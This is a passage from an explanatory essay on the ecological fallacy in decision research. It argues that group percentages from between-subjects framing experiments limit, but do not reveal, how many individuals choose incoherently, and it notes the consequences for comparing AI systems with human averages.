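# Group-level decision biases and individual incoherence: the ecological fallacy in comparing people with AI systems

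## Group averages, individual choices and what coherence requires

Psychologists and economists who study decision-making often give two groups of people the same problem, worded differently for each group. If the groups choose differently, researchers commonly conclude that people's preferences are incoherent, because they depend on the wording. But this conclusion is about individuals, and the evidence for it is a pair of percentages that describe groups. How much one can infer about individuals from those percentages is partly a statistical question, and it has become a practical one now that researchers score AI systems against human averages.

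The best-known case is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). University students had to choose between two programs to fight an outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. The 50-point gap is roughly ten times its standard error, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

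Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies. Experimenters control the wording of a problem but not how people conceive of it, so a narrower definition is more useful for experiments. In this sense, a frame is a way of describing or presenting a choice that leaves the options and outcomes the same, and a framing effect is a difference in choices between two frames of the same problem.

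On its face, we can learn very little from the disease problem about any one of the 307 students, because nobody answered both versions. A student who took the sure option in the first group might or might not have taken it in the second. Tversky and Kahneman are inconsistent about whether their claim applies to individuals. They open by saying they will present problems in which "people systematically violate" the requirements of coherence, which sounds like a claim about individuals. Later they call the effects "large and systematic, although by no means universal", and they say of another pair of problems that prospect theory, their account of risky choice, does not predict a reversal for every individual. For group data, it predicts only a shift in a certain direction.

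### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a fact that holds only of the group they belong to. The classic demonstration is the sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used data from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 percent of the native-born, a correlation of +.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people in it, and got −.526. The state data contained errors, and the correct figure is −.46, but this doesn't affect the argument. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Someone with only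 the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

Grouping can exaggerate a relation as well as reverse it. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203 among individuals, .773 across states, and .946 across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions.

Robinson gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Write r for the correlation among individuals, r_e for the correlation across areas, and r_w for the average correlation inside the areas. Let η_X and η_Y measure how strongly each trait clusters by area (the square of η is the share of the trait's variance that lies between areas). Rearranged, Robinson's equation is

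r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

The individual correlation, r, has one part that comes from differences between areas and another that comes from differences within them. State percentages can be used to calculate r_e, the correlation between areas, but not r_w, the correlation within them. When clustering by area is weak, the between-area part contributes little to r, so r can be positive even when r_e is large and negative.

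The algebra depends on the fact that a two-by-two table's row and column totals, its margins, do not determine the numbers in its four cells. The same applies to choice experiments. Suppose we could sort the students into four cells by what they would choose in both versions of the disease problem. Some would take the sure option twice, and some would gamble twice. Others would take the sure option when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about deaths, and a few might do the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman measured the margins, one from each group, and none of the cells. The margins limit what the cells can contain, but many different sets of cells fit the same two percentages.

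The census compares states, which differ from one another in many ways, whereas the experiment assigns people to wordings at random, which makes the two groups alike on average. Random assignment protects against the kind of confusion that made immigrants look literate, but it still leaves the cells of the table unknown.

The ecological fallacy applies even when the percentages in an experiment come from the very people one wants to know about. Kurz (2019) stresses this point in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, a psychologist's introduction that traces the idea to Thorndike in 1939. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, takes Robinson's basic message to be that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations.

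The ecological fallacy is closely related to the fallacy of division and Simpson's paradox. The fallacy of division is the general mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts, such as assuming that every member of a slow committee is slow. It need not involve statistics. Simpson's paradox is a numerical pattern, not an inference, in which a difference that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

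### Four rules for one chooser

Coherence is agreement among the choices of a single agent. Decision theory is about agents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as "usually an individual person". Coherence does not require different people to want the same thing.

The disease problem concerns the rule that equivalent wordings should produce the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) call this rule description invariance. A patient who chooses surgery when told that 90 of 100 people survive the operation should also choose it when told that 10 of 100 die. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment on this choice. In it, 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics gave survival rates, and 44 percent did when they gave death rates. The effect was at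 least as large among experienced physicians as among clinic patients.

A second rule extends the idea from the wording of a question to the method of asking. A person should rank two options the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Someone who would rather play gamble A than gamble B should not ask less money for A than for B. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people's prices and choices diverge systematically. A preference reversal occurs when changing the method of asking, or the set of options, changes which of two options ranks higher.

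Transitivity requires that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. The usual argument for it is the "money pump". A person who held the first two preferences but preferred cocoa to tea would pay a little to swap cocoa for coffee, again to swap coffee for tea, and again to swap tea for cocoa, and would end up with the original drink and less money.

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives a version of the independence rule of expected utility, the most technical of the four rules. Under this version, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C, because the chance of C is the same in both. For example, someone who takes $30 for sure over an 80 percent chance of $45 should also take a 25 percent chance of $30 over a 20 percent chance of $45, since the second pair offers a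 one-in-four chance of playing each option in the first. In the 1981 experiments, 78 percent of one group took the sure $30, but only 42 percent of another group took the 25 percent chance of $30.

A third group in those experiments saw the preliminary draw described as the first stage of a two-stage game and had to choose before it took place. Their odds and prizes were identical to those of the people who saw the 25 and 20 percent chances, yet 74 percent of them chose the $30. Because only the presentation differs, that contrast bears on description invariance, not independence.

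Tversky and Kahneman rank these rules by how hard they are to reject. They put invariance at the top because every theorist accepts it, often without stating it. Transitivity "could be questioned", for instance by someone who thinks that an option's value depends on what one would regret giving up for it. Many theorists have abandoned independence after counterexamples by Allais and Ellsberg. (Their list leaves out the pricing rule and includes dominance, the rule that one should never take an option that is worse in some respect and better in none.) How serious it is to call someone incoherent therefore depends on which rule they break. It is easier to find a respectable theory that permits breaking independence than one that permits breaking invariance.

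### What each experimental design reveals

The disease problem has a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version. In a within-subject design, the same person answers both. List (2025) explains in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that a between-subjects experiment yields two separate distributions of answers, and the difference between their averages is the average effect of the treatment. A within-subject experiment can also yield the joint distribution, which shows who gave which pair of answers. In Robinson's terms, the first design gives the margins and the second can give the cells. List cites a survey of two volumes of the journal *Experimental Economics* in which 41 of 58 studies were between-subjects, so published evidence often consists of margins.

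A note at the end of the 1981 paper shows how much the cells can add. Tversky and Kahneman gave the money gambles, this time without real payoffs, to 205 people who each answered all the versions. Counting up their figures for the two simple choices gives this table:

| | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure | 26 | 85 | 111 |
| 80% chance of $45 | 24 | 70 | 94 |
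| Total | 50 | 155 | 205 |

In the group totals, the share choosing the $30 option falls from 54 percent to 24 percent, a shift of 30 points. But 109 of the 205 people, or 53 percent, gave a pair of answers that violated the independence rule. Most of them switched in the direction prospect theory predicts, but 24 switched the other way, which partly offset the change in the totals. The same totals could also result from only 61 people switching.

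List argues that within-subject data can be read as a joint distribution of stable individual responses only under three further assumptions: every participant completes both conditions, answers do not change merely because time passes, and the first condition does not affect answers in the second. The third assumption is usually the hardest to defend. It is especially doubtful in a framing experiment, because a person who remembers the first wording may notice that the second describes the same options and give a matching answer.

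The table also shows that combining a group's modal choices, the options chosen most often in each problem, can produce a pattern that most members did not follow. The modal choices were the sure $30 in the first problem and the 20 percent chance of $45 in the second, but only 85 of the 205 respondents (41 percent) chose both.

Regenwetter and Robinson (a different Robinson) object to the practice in general in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017). They write that researchers often take what most people chose in each problem and compare the resulting pattern with the preference pattern that a theory predicts. This comparison rests on fallacies of generalization and composition. Replicating the experiment does not help, because it reproduces the percentages without correcting the inference. The objection seems right for claims about individuals, but the percentages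 may be all that someone needs to predict how a crowd of voters or customers will respond to a change of wording.

The main alternative to individual incoherence as an explanation of odd group patterns is that the group mixes people with different preferences, each of them consistent. If 60 people in 100 always take the sure thing and 40 always gamble, the group takes the sure thing 60 percent of the time, though no individual does. Whether a group can be incoherent when all its members are coherent depends on which rule of coherence is in question and on how the experimenter collected the choices.

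### The inference in three steps

The usual reading of a framing experiment can now be set out as an argument:

1. The group's choices differ between the two versions of the problem.
2. So individuals' choices differ: the same person would choose one way in one version and another way in the other.
3. So individuals are incoherent.

The first step is an observation, and in the disease problem it is well supported. The second step moves from a claim about groups to a claim about individuals, which risks the ecological fallacy. It is also ambiguous, because "individuals" may mean some, most or all of them, and "most" requires far stronger evidence than "some". The third step requires a rule that the changed choice breaks. The two versions must be equivalent for the person choosing, and the answers must express preferences rather than a slip or a change of mind.

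Even if the second step fails, people may still be incoherent. Group data can conceal incoherence because two groups can give identical percentages even when many of their members would switch choices, as long as equal numbers would switch in each direction.

Researchers now give such problems to language models and compare the results with percentages pooled from a sample of people. They can ask the same model both versions of the disease problem and check whether its answers agree. The human figures, 72 and 22 percent, don't include both answers from any one person. A researcher who uses those two figures to call the model more coherent than people, or just as biased, is assuming that every person in the sample would have answered the two versions inconsistently.

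## Reversals that groups of consistent people can produce

A group of people with different but individually consistent preferences can produce at least six kinds of reversal. For each kind, however, some results could not come from such a group.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three people are choosing among apartments A, B and C. A has the lowest rent, B is the largest, and C is the closest to work. The person who cares about rent ranks them A, B, C. The person who wants space ranks them B, C, A, and the person who hates commuting ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is transitive.

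This is the Condorcet paradox, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang point out in *Reply to Commentaries* that anyone can use it to make people look intransitive by finding options with three competing attributes and people who each care about a different one. They call this "a recipe for creating artifacts".

Mixtures cannot produce every cycle, however. A transitive person can hold at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because holding all three would be a cycle. In a group of transitive people, the three percentages therefore add up to at most 200. The apartment hunters reach this ceiling exactly, with two-thirds on each comparison. If 70 percent of a group preferred A to B, 70 percent preferred B to C, and 70 percent preferred C to A, the total would be 210, which no mixture of transitive people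 could produce. Researchers usually write the limit as the triangle inequality:

P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1

Here P_AB is the share who prefer A to B, and so on.

Majority choices can form a cycle even when every underlying ranking is transitive, and can look transitive even when the choices could not have come from transitive rankings. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) imagines two professors who repeatedly choose where to meet a student. The first picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, because this professor prefers whichever place is closest to that day's classroom. The second picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. Only the second professor's choices cannot come from transitive rankings, although she seems more rational because her majority choices contain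 no cycle. If she ranks A above B on 90 percent of occasions and B above C on 90 percent, she must do both on at least 80 percent, and on all of those she should pick A over C. The rankings in this example vary from day to day within one person, as they might across runs of a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to a group of people who each have one fixed ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, many from experiments designed to find intransitive choices. Twelve had percentages outside the range that transitive rankings allow, but only four by a statistically significant margin. With a 5 percent error rate, chance alone could produce about five. The researchers put little weight on this result because some of the experiments let participants revisit earlier answers, which breaks the test's assumption that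 choices are independent. Passing the test also shows only that a data set is compatible with transitive people.

Mixtures can also imitate a subtler kind of inconsistency. In an experiment on snack foods that Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalyzes, 84 percent of choices favored KitKat over M&M's and 58 percent favored M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61 percent favored KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If the group were one person who chose more reliably the further apart two options were in value, KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least 84 percent of the time. An economist might conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are unusually hard to compare. But the following mixture gives exactly the same percentages, with everyone choosing the same way every time:

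| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

The fruit lovers lower KitKat's share in the last comparison, but most of them still prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si ran a statistical test on the snack data and on a second data set, in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the results better than difficult comparisons did.

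Si also gives an example in which 90 percent of choices favor A over B, 90 percent favor B over C, and 60 percent favor A over C. No mixture of fixed transitive rankings can explain these numbers, because they violate the triangle inequality. Yet a single person who preferred A to B to C could produce them by making more mistakes on A and C, if that pair was hard to compare. So a violation rules out a group in which everyone always follows a fixed transitive ranking, but it doesn't show that anyone's underlying preferences are intransitive.

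### Adding an option

A second type of reversal occurs when a new option changes which of two existing options is more popular. Consider 100 people with these rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 40 | C | B | A |

If only A and B are available, B wins 60 to 40. When C becomes available, 40 of B's supporters switch to C because they like it best, so A beats B 40 to 20 even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The same reversal can happen in an election when a third candidate takes votes from only one of the other two.

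A's share stayed at 40 in this example. With fixed rankings, it could have fallen but not risen, because anyone who picks A from all three options ranks A above B and would also have picked A from just those two. The assumption that a new option never raises the share of an existing one is called regularity, and it holds for every mixture of people with fixed rankings.

Cai and Pleskac's meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, distinguishes cases where a new option changes one existing option's share relative to another from cases where it raises an existing option's absolute share. A mixture of consistent people can produce many changes in relative share but no increase in absolute share, so it is important to know which kind of share an experiment measured.

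In the compromise effect, an option gains appeal when a new option makes it the middle one. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. When people chose between the low and medium cameras, about half chose each. When another group could also choose the high camera, about a quarter chose the low one, half the medium one and a quarter the high one. A mixture of consistent people could produce these figures, because the medium camera's share did not rise, but the mixture would have to be an odd one. Since the medium camera's share did not fall either, everyone who chose the high camera would have to be someone who preferred the low camera to the medium one. About a quarter of people would therefore rank the cameras high, low, medium. That ranking is coherent, but it's hard to believe that so many buyers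 have it while nobody ranks the cameras high, medium, low.

The attraction effect is a clearer case. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36 percent of one group chose a nice pen over $6. When another group was also offered a less attractive pen, a larger share chose the nice one. This violates regularity, so if the increase was not due to chance, at least some people did not follow a fixed ranking. Several attempts to replicate the effect have failed, however. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how much effort it took to consider the options. The attraction effect appeared only at the intermediate level of effort, where a mixture of fixed rankings could not explain the choices. The data were still compatible with a model in which people have different stable preferences but don't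 always consider every option.

Even when an effect is real for some people, the average can describe them poorly. Liew, Howe and Little sorted participants in experiments of this type into clusters by their pattern of choices, and no cluster resembled the average. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* recounts that one cluster showed a strong compromise effect, another favored one of the extreme options, and the remaining four favored the other extreme.

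Group percentages that satisfy regularity are not evidence that the individuals are consistent, either. Caliari and Petri (2024) show this with a dinner menu in *Irrational Random Utility Models*. Suppose half the diners prefer chicken to steak, the other half prefer steak to chicken, and everyone ranks frogs' legs last. Chicken and steak get 50 percent each, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. Now suppose half the diners switch from chicken to steak when frogs' legs are available, and the other half switch from steak to chicken. Every diner is inconsistent, but the percentages are the same because the switches cancel out.

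This disguise depends on the types being nearly equal in number. If 51 percent of diners choose chicken from each menu, only 49 percent choose steak from the short menu. At most 49 percent can therefore switch from steak to chicken, so at least 2 percent must choose chicken both times.

### Choosing and pricing

Comparing choices with average prices can create a preference reversal from consistent valuations. Suppose three people consider a safe bet, which offers a good chance of a small prize, and a long shot, which offers a small chance of a large one. They value the bets as follows:

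| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $4 | $3 |
| Person 2 | $4 | $3 |
| Person 3 | $4 | $12 |
| Mean | $4 | $6 |
| Median | $4 | $3 |

Each person chooses the bet they value more, so two of the three choose the safe bet. But the long shot has the higher mean price. The group seems to prefer the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing, because one person who values the long shot highly can raise its mean price by any amount but has only one vote.

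Using medians removes the reversal here, since the median price of the long shot is only $3, but medians don't always prevent reversals. Suppose three people value the safe bet at $1, $5 and $9, and the long shot at $2, $6 and $3 respectively. Two of them prefer the long shot, but the safe bet has the higher median price. This can happen because the person who gives the median price for one bet may not be the person who gives it for the other.

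It is safer to turn each person's prices into a ranking before averaging. Researchers can then compare the share of people who price an option higher with the share who choose it. If they randomly assign people to either price or choose, a mixture of consistent people should give the same share in both groups, apart from chance.

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports such a comparison. Americans recruited online considered two macarons delivered now and three delivered in a week. Among those asked to choose, 43 percent preferred the three later macarons. Among those asked instead how much they would pay for each option, 76 percent put a higher price on the later one. However, this analysis excluded the 59 people who gave both options the same price, while people asked to choose could not say they were indifferent.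 If most of those 59 would have picked the earlier macarons when forced to choose, much of the gap would disappear.

A second experiment, on home cleaning, fixed this problem by letting choosers say they were indifferent. Across both methods, only 14 of the 200 participants were indifferent, and the gap between choosers and pricers was 65 points when the sooner option was available the next day. Differences in taste can't explain a gap that large between randomly assigned groups, so at least some people's rankings must have depended on the method.

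An artifact of group means also can't explain the reversals in the classic experiments on bets, where each person both chose between bets and priced them. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that the opposite combination is far less frequent.

### Effects that change direction

Many experiments test whether an effect depends on some other condition. Researchers call this dependence an interaction, or a crossover interaction if the effect changes direction, helping in one condition and hurting in the other. They tend to find crossovers especially convincing because a general tendency to give high or low answers cannot easily produce them.

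Suppose a store adds technical details to its advertisements for cameras and toasters, and asks customers to rate the products. Half the customers are hobbyists who enjoy the details, and the other half dislike jargon:

| Change in rating | Cameras | Toasters |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | +6 | +1 |
| People who dislike jargon | −1 | −6 |
| Average | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Details make both cameras and toasters more appealing to hobbyists and less appealing to everyone else. The reversal, in which details seem to help cameras and hurt toasters, appears only when the two groups are averaged together.

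Part of the average pattern is accurate. In both segments, the effect of the details is 5 points more favorable for cameras than for toasters, and the average effects also differ by 5 points. Averaging on a common scale can't create an interaction if no segment has one, but it can create the change of sign that a theory of reversals usually needs.

In *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*, Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000) argue that this is a general problem for between-subjects experiments. Even when random assignment makes the comparison of averages valid, the pattern that matters to the theory may hold for few individuals or none. They show that mixing segments can produce crossover interactions and some of the effects that researchers had attributed to changes in the set of options.

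They propose four ways of ruling out a mixture, which researchers can use separately or together:

- **Prior considerations.** The segments that a mixture needs may be implausible, like the camera buyers who like the medium camera least.
- **Derived properties.** Some patterns are mathematically impossible for a mixture. An increase in an option's absolute share is an example.
- **Diagnostic statistics.** Researchers can calculate measures from the data that indicate whether hidden segments could be responsible.
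- **Latent class models.** These are statistical models that estimate how many types of people a sample contains and how each type responds.

Some theories assume that the same principle works equally for everyone, apart from random error. Hutchinson and colleagues think such a theory is in serious trouble if none of these diagnostics rules out a mixture. They add that the diagnostics "can expose the weakness in the theory but not fix it". Researchers still have to find out what distinguishes the segments.

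If the two effects are large enough, they can't come entirely from separate segments of people. Suppose that details raise the share of people willing to buy a camera from 10 to 90 percent, and lower the share willing to buy a toaster from 90 to 10 percent. At least 80 percent of people must then become willing to buy the camera, and at least 80 percent must become unwilling to buy the toaster, so at least 60 percent must do both. The average rating changes of +2.5 and −2.5 don't guarantee this overlap, because large changes in a few people's ratings could produce them.

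A reasonable worry is that anyone who dislikes a result can invent unseen types of people to explain it. Judging by its title, Shugan's 2006 marketing journal editorial, *Errors in the Variables, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Other Ways of Hiding Statistical Error*, takes a dim view of this. The objection is strongest when the mixture explanation would fit any result, and weaker when the explanation makes predictions that data could easily refute, such as the triangle inequality. Si compared how many possible data sets different models allow, for up to five options. The mixture model, which includes only differences between people, always allowed fewer than a model of one representative person whose comparisons vary freely in difficulty.

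### Averaging impatience

A discount factor measures how much a person values a future benefit compared with the same benefit now. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit a year away at 90 percent of its immediate value, and a benefit two years away at 81 percent. If the factor is constant, a person who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one will still prefer it when both rewards move further away by the same amount.

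The average of two constant discount factors doesn't behave this way. Take one person with a factor of 0.9 and another with a factor of 0.5:

| Delay | Patient person | Impatient person | Average | A constant factor of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The average value the two people place on the benefit falls by 30 percent in the first year but by only about 24 percent in the second. After many years the impatient person places almost no value on the benefit, so the average depends almost entirely on the patient person and falls by about 10 percent a year. An economist who fitted one discount curve to this pair would find present bias, a special impatience about immediate rewards that fades when all the rewards are in the future, even though neither person has this bias.

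Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example with an actual reversal. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience has one of 0.8. They decide together by adding their discounted utilities. Ten units of utility each today are worth 20 to the pair, while 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 now. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they wait. Alone, Constantine would take the earlier reward in both cases and Patience the later one.

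The result is general. Suppose everyone gets the same utility from a given reward, but at least two people with different discount factors have some weight in the total. Jackson and Yariv prove that the weighted sum of their utilities is always present-biased. The constant factor that would match the group's valuation at a delay of t is

δ̂_t = (Σ w_i δ_i^t)^(1/t)

where δ_i is person i's discount factor and w_i is that person's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. This number rises with the delay. For the pair in the table, it is 0.70 over one year, about 0.73 over two and about 0.84 over ten. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a benefit at delay t at exactly 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists often use to describe impatient individuals.

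Jackson and Yariv warn econometricians that averaging a population's behavior can make people look time-inconsistent when they are not. One person's decisions for a group can mislead in the same way. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they asked participants to act as "social planners" for people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. But a planner who wanted to maximize the others' total utility would also have made present-biased choices, so these results are little evidence of how the planners discount their own rewards.

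This explanation works for averaged valuations but not for the percentage of people who choose each option. In a vote between the two rewards, Constantine and Patience would split one to one at every delay. In any mixture of people with fixed, constant discount factors, nobody changes their choice when both dates move back equally, so the percentages shouldn't change either.

In the macaron experiment, 43 percent of one group chose three macarons in a week over two now, while 88 percent of another randomly assigned group chose three in 52 weeks over two in 51. No mixture of people who each discount at a constant rate could produce this 45-point difference, so at least some people must not discount that way or must have had another reason to treat the two offers differently. Someone who is hungry now, for instance, has a reason to want two macarons today that doesn't apply to a delivery in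 51 weeks.

### Shoppers who look loss-averse

The examples so far mostly involve experiments, in which researchers decide who sees what. In everyday data, people partly sort themselves into situations, so differences between people can look like a bias for another reason.

Loss aversion is the tendency to respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Marketing researchers looked for it in scanner panel data, records of what households buy at supermarket checkouts. They assumed that each shopper has a reference price, roughly what the shopper expects to pay, and treats a higher price as a loss and a lower one as a gain. Several studies found that shoppers responded more strongly to losses, and some researchers came to regard this as an established generalization.

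Bell and Lattin (2000) argue in *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data* that differences in price sensitivity between shoppers had inflated estimates of loss aversion. Price-sensitive shoppers tend to have low reference prices, so more of the prices they encounter count as losses, while less sensitive shoppers tend to have higher reference prices and encounter more gains. When researchers pool the two groups, the responses to losses come mostly from people who respond strongly to any price change.

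Suppose orange juice costs $3. A thrifty shopper has a reference price of $2, and each extra dollar makes her 20 percentage points less likely to buy. A relaxed shopper has a reference price of $4, and each extra dollar makes him only 4 points less likely to buy. At $3, she faces a $1 loss and is 20 points less likely to buy than at her reference price, while he has a $1 gain and is 4 points more likely to buy than at his. In the pooled data, losses seem to have five times the effect of gains, even though each shopper responds equally to both.

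Bell and Lattin tested their explanation on purchases of refrigerated orange juice, then on 11 other product categories. In every category, estimated loss aversion fell once they allowed for differences in price sensitivity. It often became statistically insignificant, but in some categories it did not disappear. They also tried a model in which shoppers have a separate reference price for each brand. In that model, price-sensitive shoppers were not noticeably more likely to face losses, and the estimates of loss aversion were small and insignificant, as one would expect if sorting caused much of the original effect.

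As Bell and Lattin note, ignored differences between people typically push an estimated effect toward zero, but here they created or exaggerated one. To rule out a mixture as the cause, researchers would need to find the stronger response to losses among shoppers who are equally sensitive to price, or within a single shopper's purchases. Random assignment would also prevent the sorting. If a store could decide by lottery which shoppers faced a price $1 above their own reference price and which faced one $1 below it, thrifty and relaxed shoppers would be equally common in both groups.

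## What a framing effect implies about individuals

Framing experiments randomly assign people to wordings, a step the supermarket data lacked. A mixture of consistent people therefore cannot explain a framing effect. If 60 percent of students would take the sure program in the disease problem under either wording and the rest would always gamble, random assignment would give both groups about the same mix, and about 60 percent of each would take the sure program. A different mix would change that figure, but it would still be about the same in both groups. If the gap between the groups is too large to be chance, some students would answer the two wordings differently.

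The reversals that mixtures can produce are between answers to different questions, such as A against B and B against C, or between statistics that weight people differently, such as a vote and an average price. A framing experiment instead compares one statistic, the share of people who choose an option, across two versions of what should be the same question.

### The proof and its assumptions

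Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, formalize this argument. Let Y_i(0) equal 1 if person i would choose a particular option under frame 0, and 0 otherwise. Y_i(1) is defined the same way for frame 1. Person i is consistent if Y_i(0) = Y_i(1). A between-subjects experiment reveals only one of these values for each person.

Proving that some people switch requires only the assumption that the frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose under either frame. Goldin and Reck call this frame exogeneity, and random assignment guarantees it. The share choosing the option in the frame 0 group therefore estimates the average of Y_i(0) over everyone, including the people who never saw frame 0. The other group does the same for Y_i(1). If everyone were consistent, Y_i(0) would equal Y_i(1) for each person and the two averages would be equal,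 so if the averages differ, someone is inconsistent. The argument also works for people who choose partly at random, since equal probabilities under both frames would again give equal expected shares.

Switching shows incoherence only if the person's preference between the options doesn't depend on the frame, an assumption Goldin and Reck call frame separability. Someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer has switched, but the season is a reason to want something different, so it isn't a frame. If the preference stays fixed, a person who switches must have chosen against it at least once. A framing effect therefore contradicts the usual assumption in economics that people's choices always reveal what they prefer. The percentages can't show whether the two wordings of the disease problem satisfy frame separability.

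### Limits on the switching share

The switching share is the fraction of people who would choose differently under the two frames. Although a between-subjects experiment can't measure it, the two percentages limit it from both sides. Let p be the share who take the sure option when they read about lives saved, and q the share who take it when they read about deaths. Everyone belongs in one of four cells:

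| | Sure option for deaths | Gamble for deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option for lives saved | a | b | p |
| Gamble for lives saved | c | d | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The switchers are in cells b and c. Since p = a + b and q = a + c, the gap p − q equals b − c. Neither b nor c can be negative, so b + c must be at least as large as the gap. In the other direction, b can't exceed its row total, p, or its column total, 1 − q, and c can't exceed 1 − p or q. Both cells can reach their ceilings at once. If b fills its row, for example, then a is zero and c fills its column. This gives

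|p − q| ≤ switching share ≤ min(p, 1 − q) + min(1 − p, q)

For the disease problem, p is 0.72 and q is 0.22, so the switching share is between 50 and 94 percent. These are the two extreme populations:

| What people would choose | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option both times | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for lives saved, sure option for deaths | 0% | 22% |
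| Gamble both times | 28% | 6% |
| Switching share | 50% | 94% |

The share of people who switch can exceed 50 percent only if some switch in the unexpected direction, choosing the gamble when they read about lives saved and the sure option when they read about deaths. Each percentage point of these people adds two points to the total share who switch, because one more point of people must switch in the expected direction to keep the gap at 50.

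The disease problem supports a much stronger claim about individuals than "some people switch", but it doesn't quite establish that most people do. The 50-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the minimum share who switch could be nearer 40 percent. If the two percentages are accurate, at least 6 percent of people must be consistent, so it is false that everyone switches.

These limits can be wide. For the money gambles that 205 people answered in every version, the group totals alone were consistent with anywhere from 30 to 79 percent of people giving a pair of answers that broke the independence rule. The true figure was 53 percent.

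The upper limit has little to do with the size of the gap. It depends on how close the two percentages come to adding up to 100:

| Shares choosing an option under the two frames | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% and 30% | 40% | 100% |
| 18% and 44% (radiation over surgery) | 26% | 62% |

If half of each group takes the sure option, perhaps nobody switches, or perhaps everybody does and the switches cancel out, as they did for the diners choosing between chicken and steak. Goldin and Reck note that when the two shares add up to exactly 100 percent, the data can't rule out that everyone is inconsistent. A researcher who finds no gap has therefore shown only that the frame has no average effect. Two groups that both choose an option 90 percent of the time are much better evidence of coherence than two groups that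 both split evenly.

### What the consistent people prefer

With stronger assumptions, we can also use the same two percentages to infer something about what people want. Goldin and Reck give the example of an internet company that wants to use customers' data for advertising. Suppose that 40 percent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. The frame is the default. How many customers really prefer to share their data?

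Their answer relies on two more assumptions. The first, frame monotonicity, is that no customer would share data when sharing is not the default but decline when it is. The second, the consistency principle, is that a customer who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.

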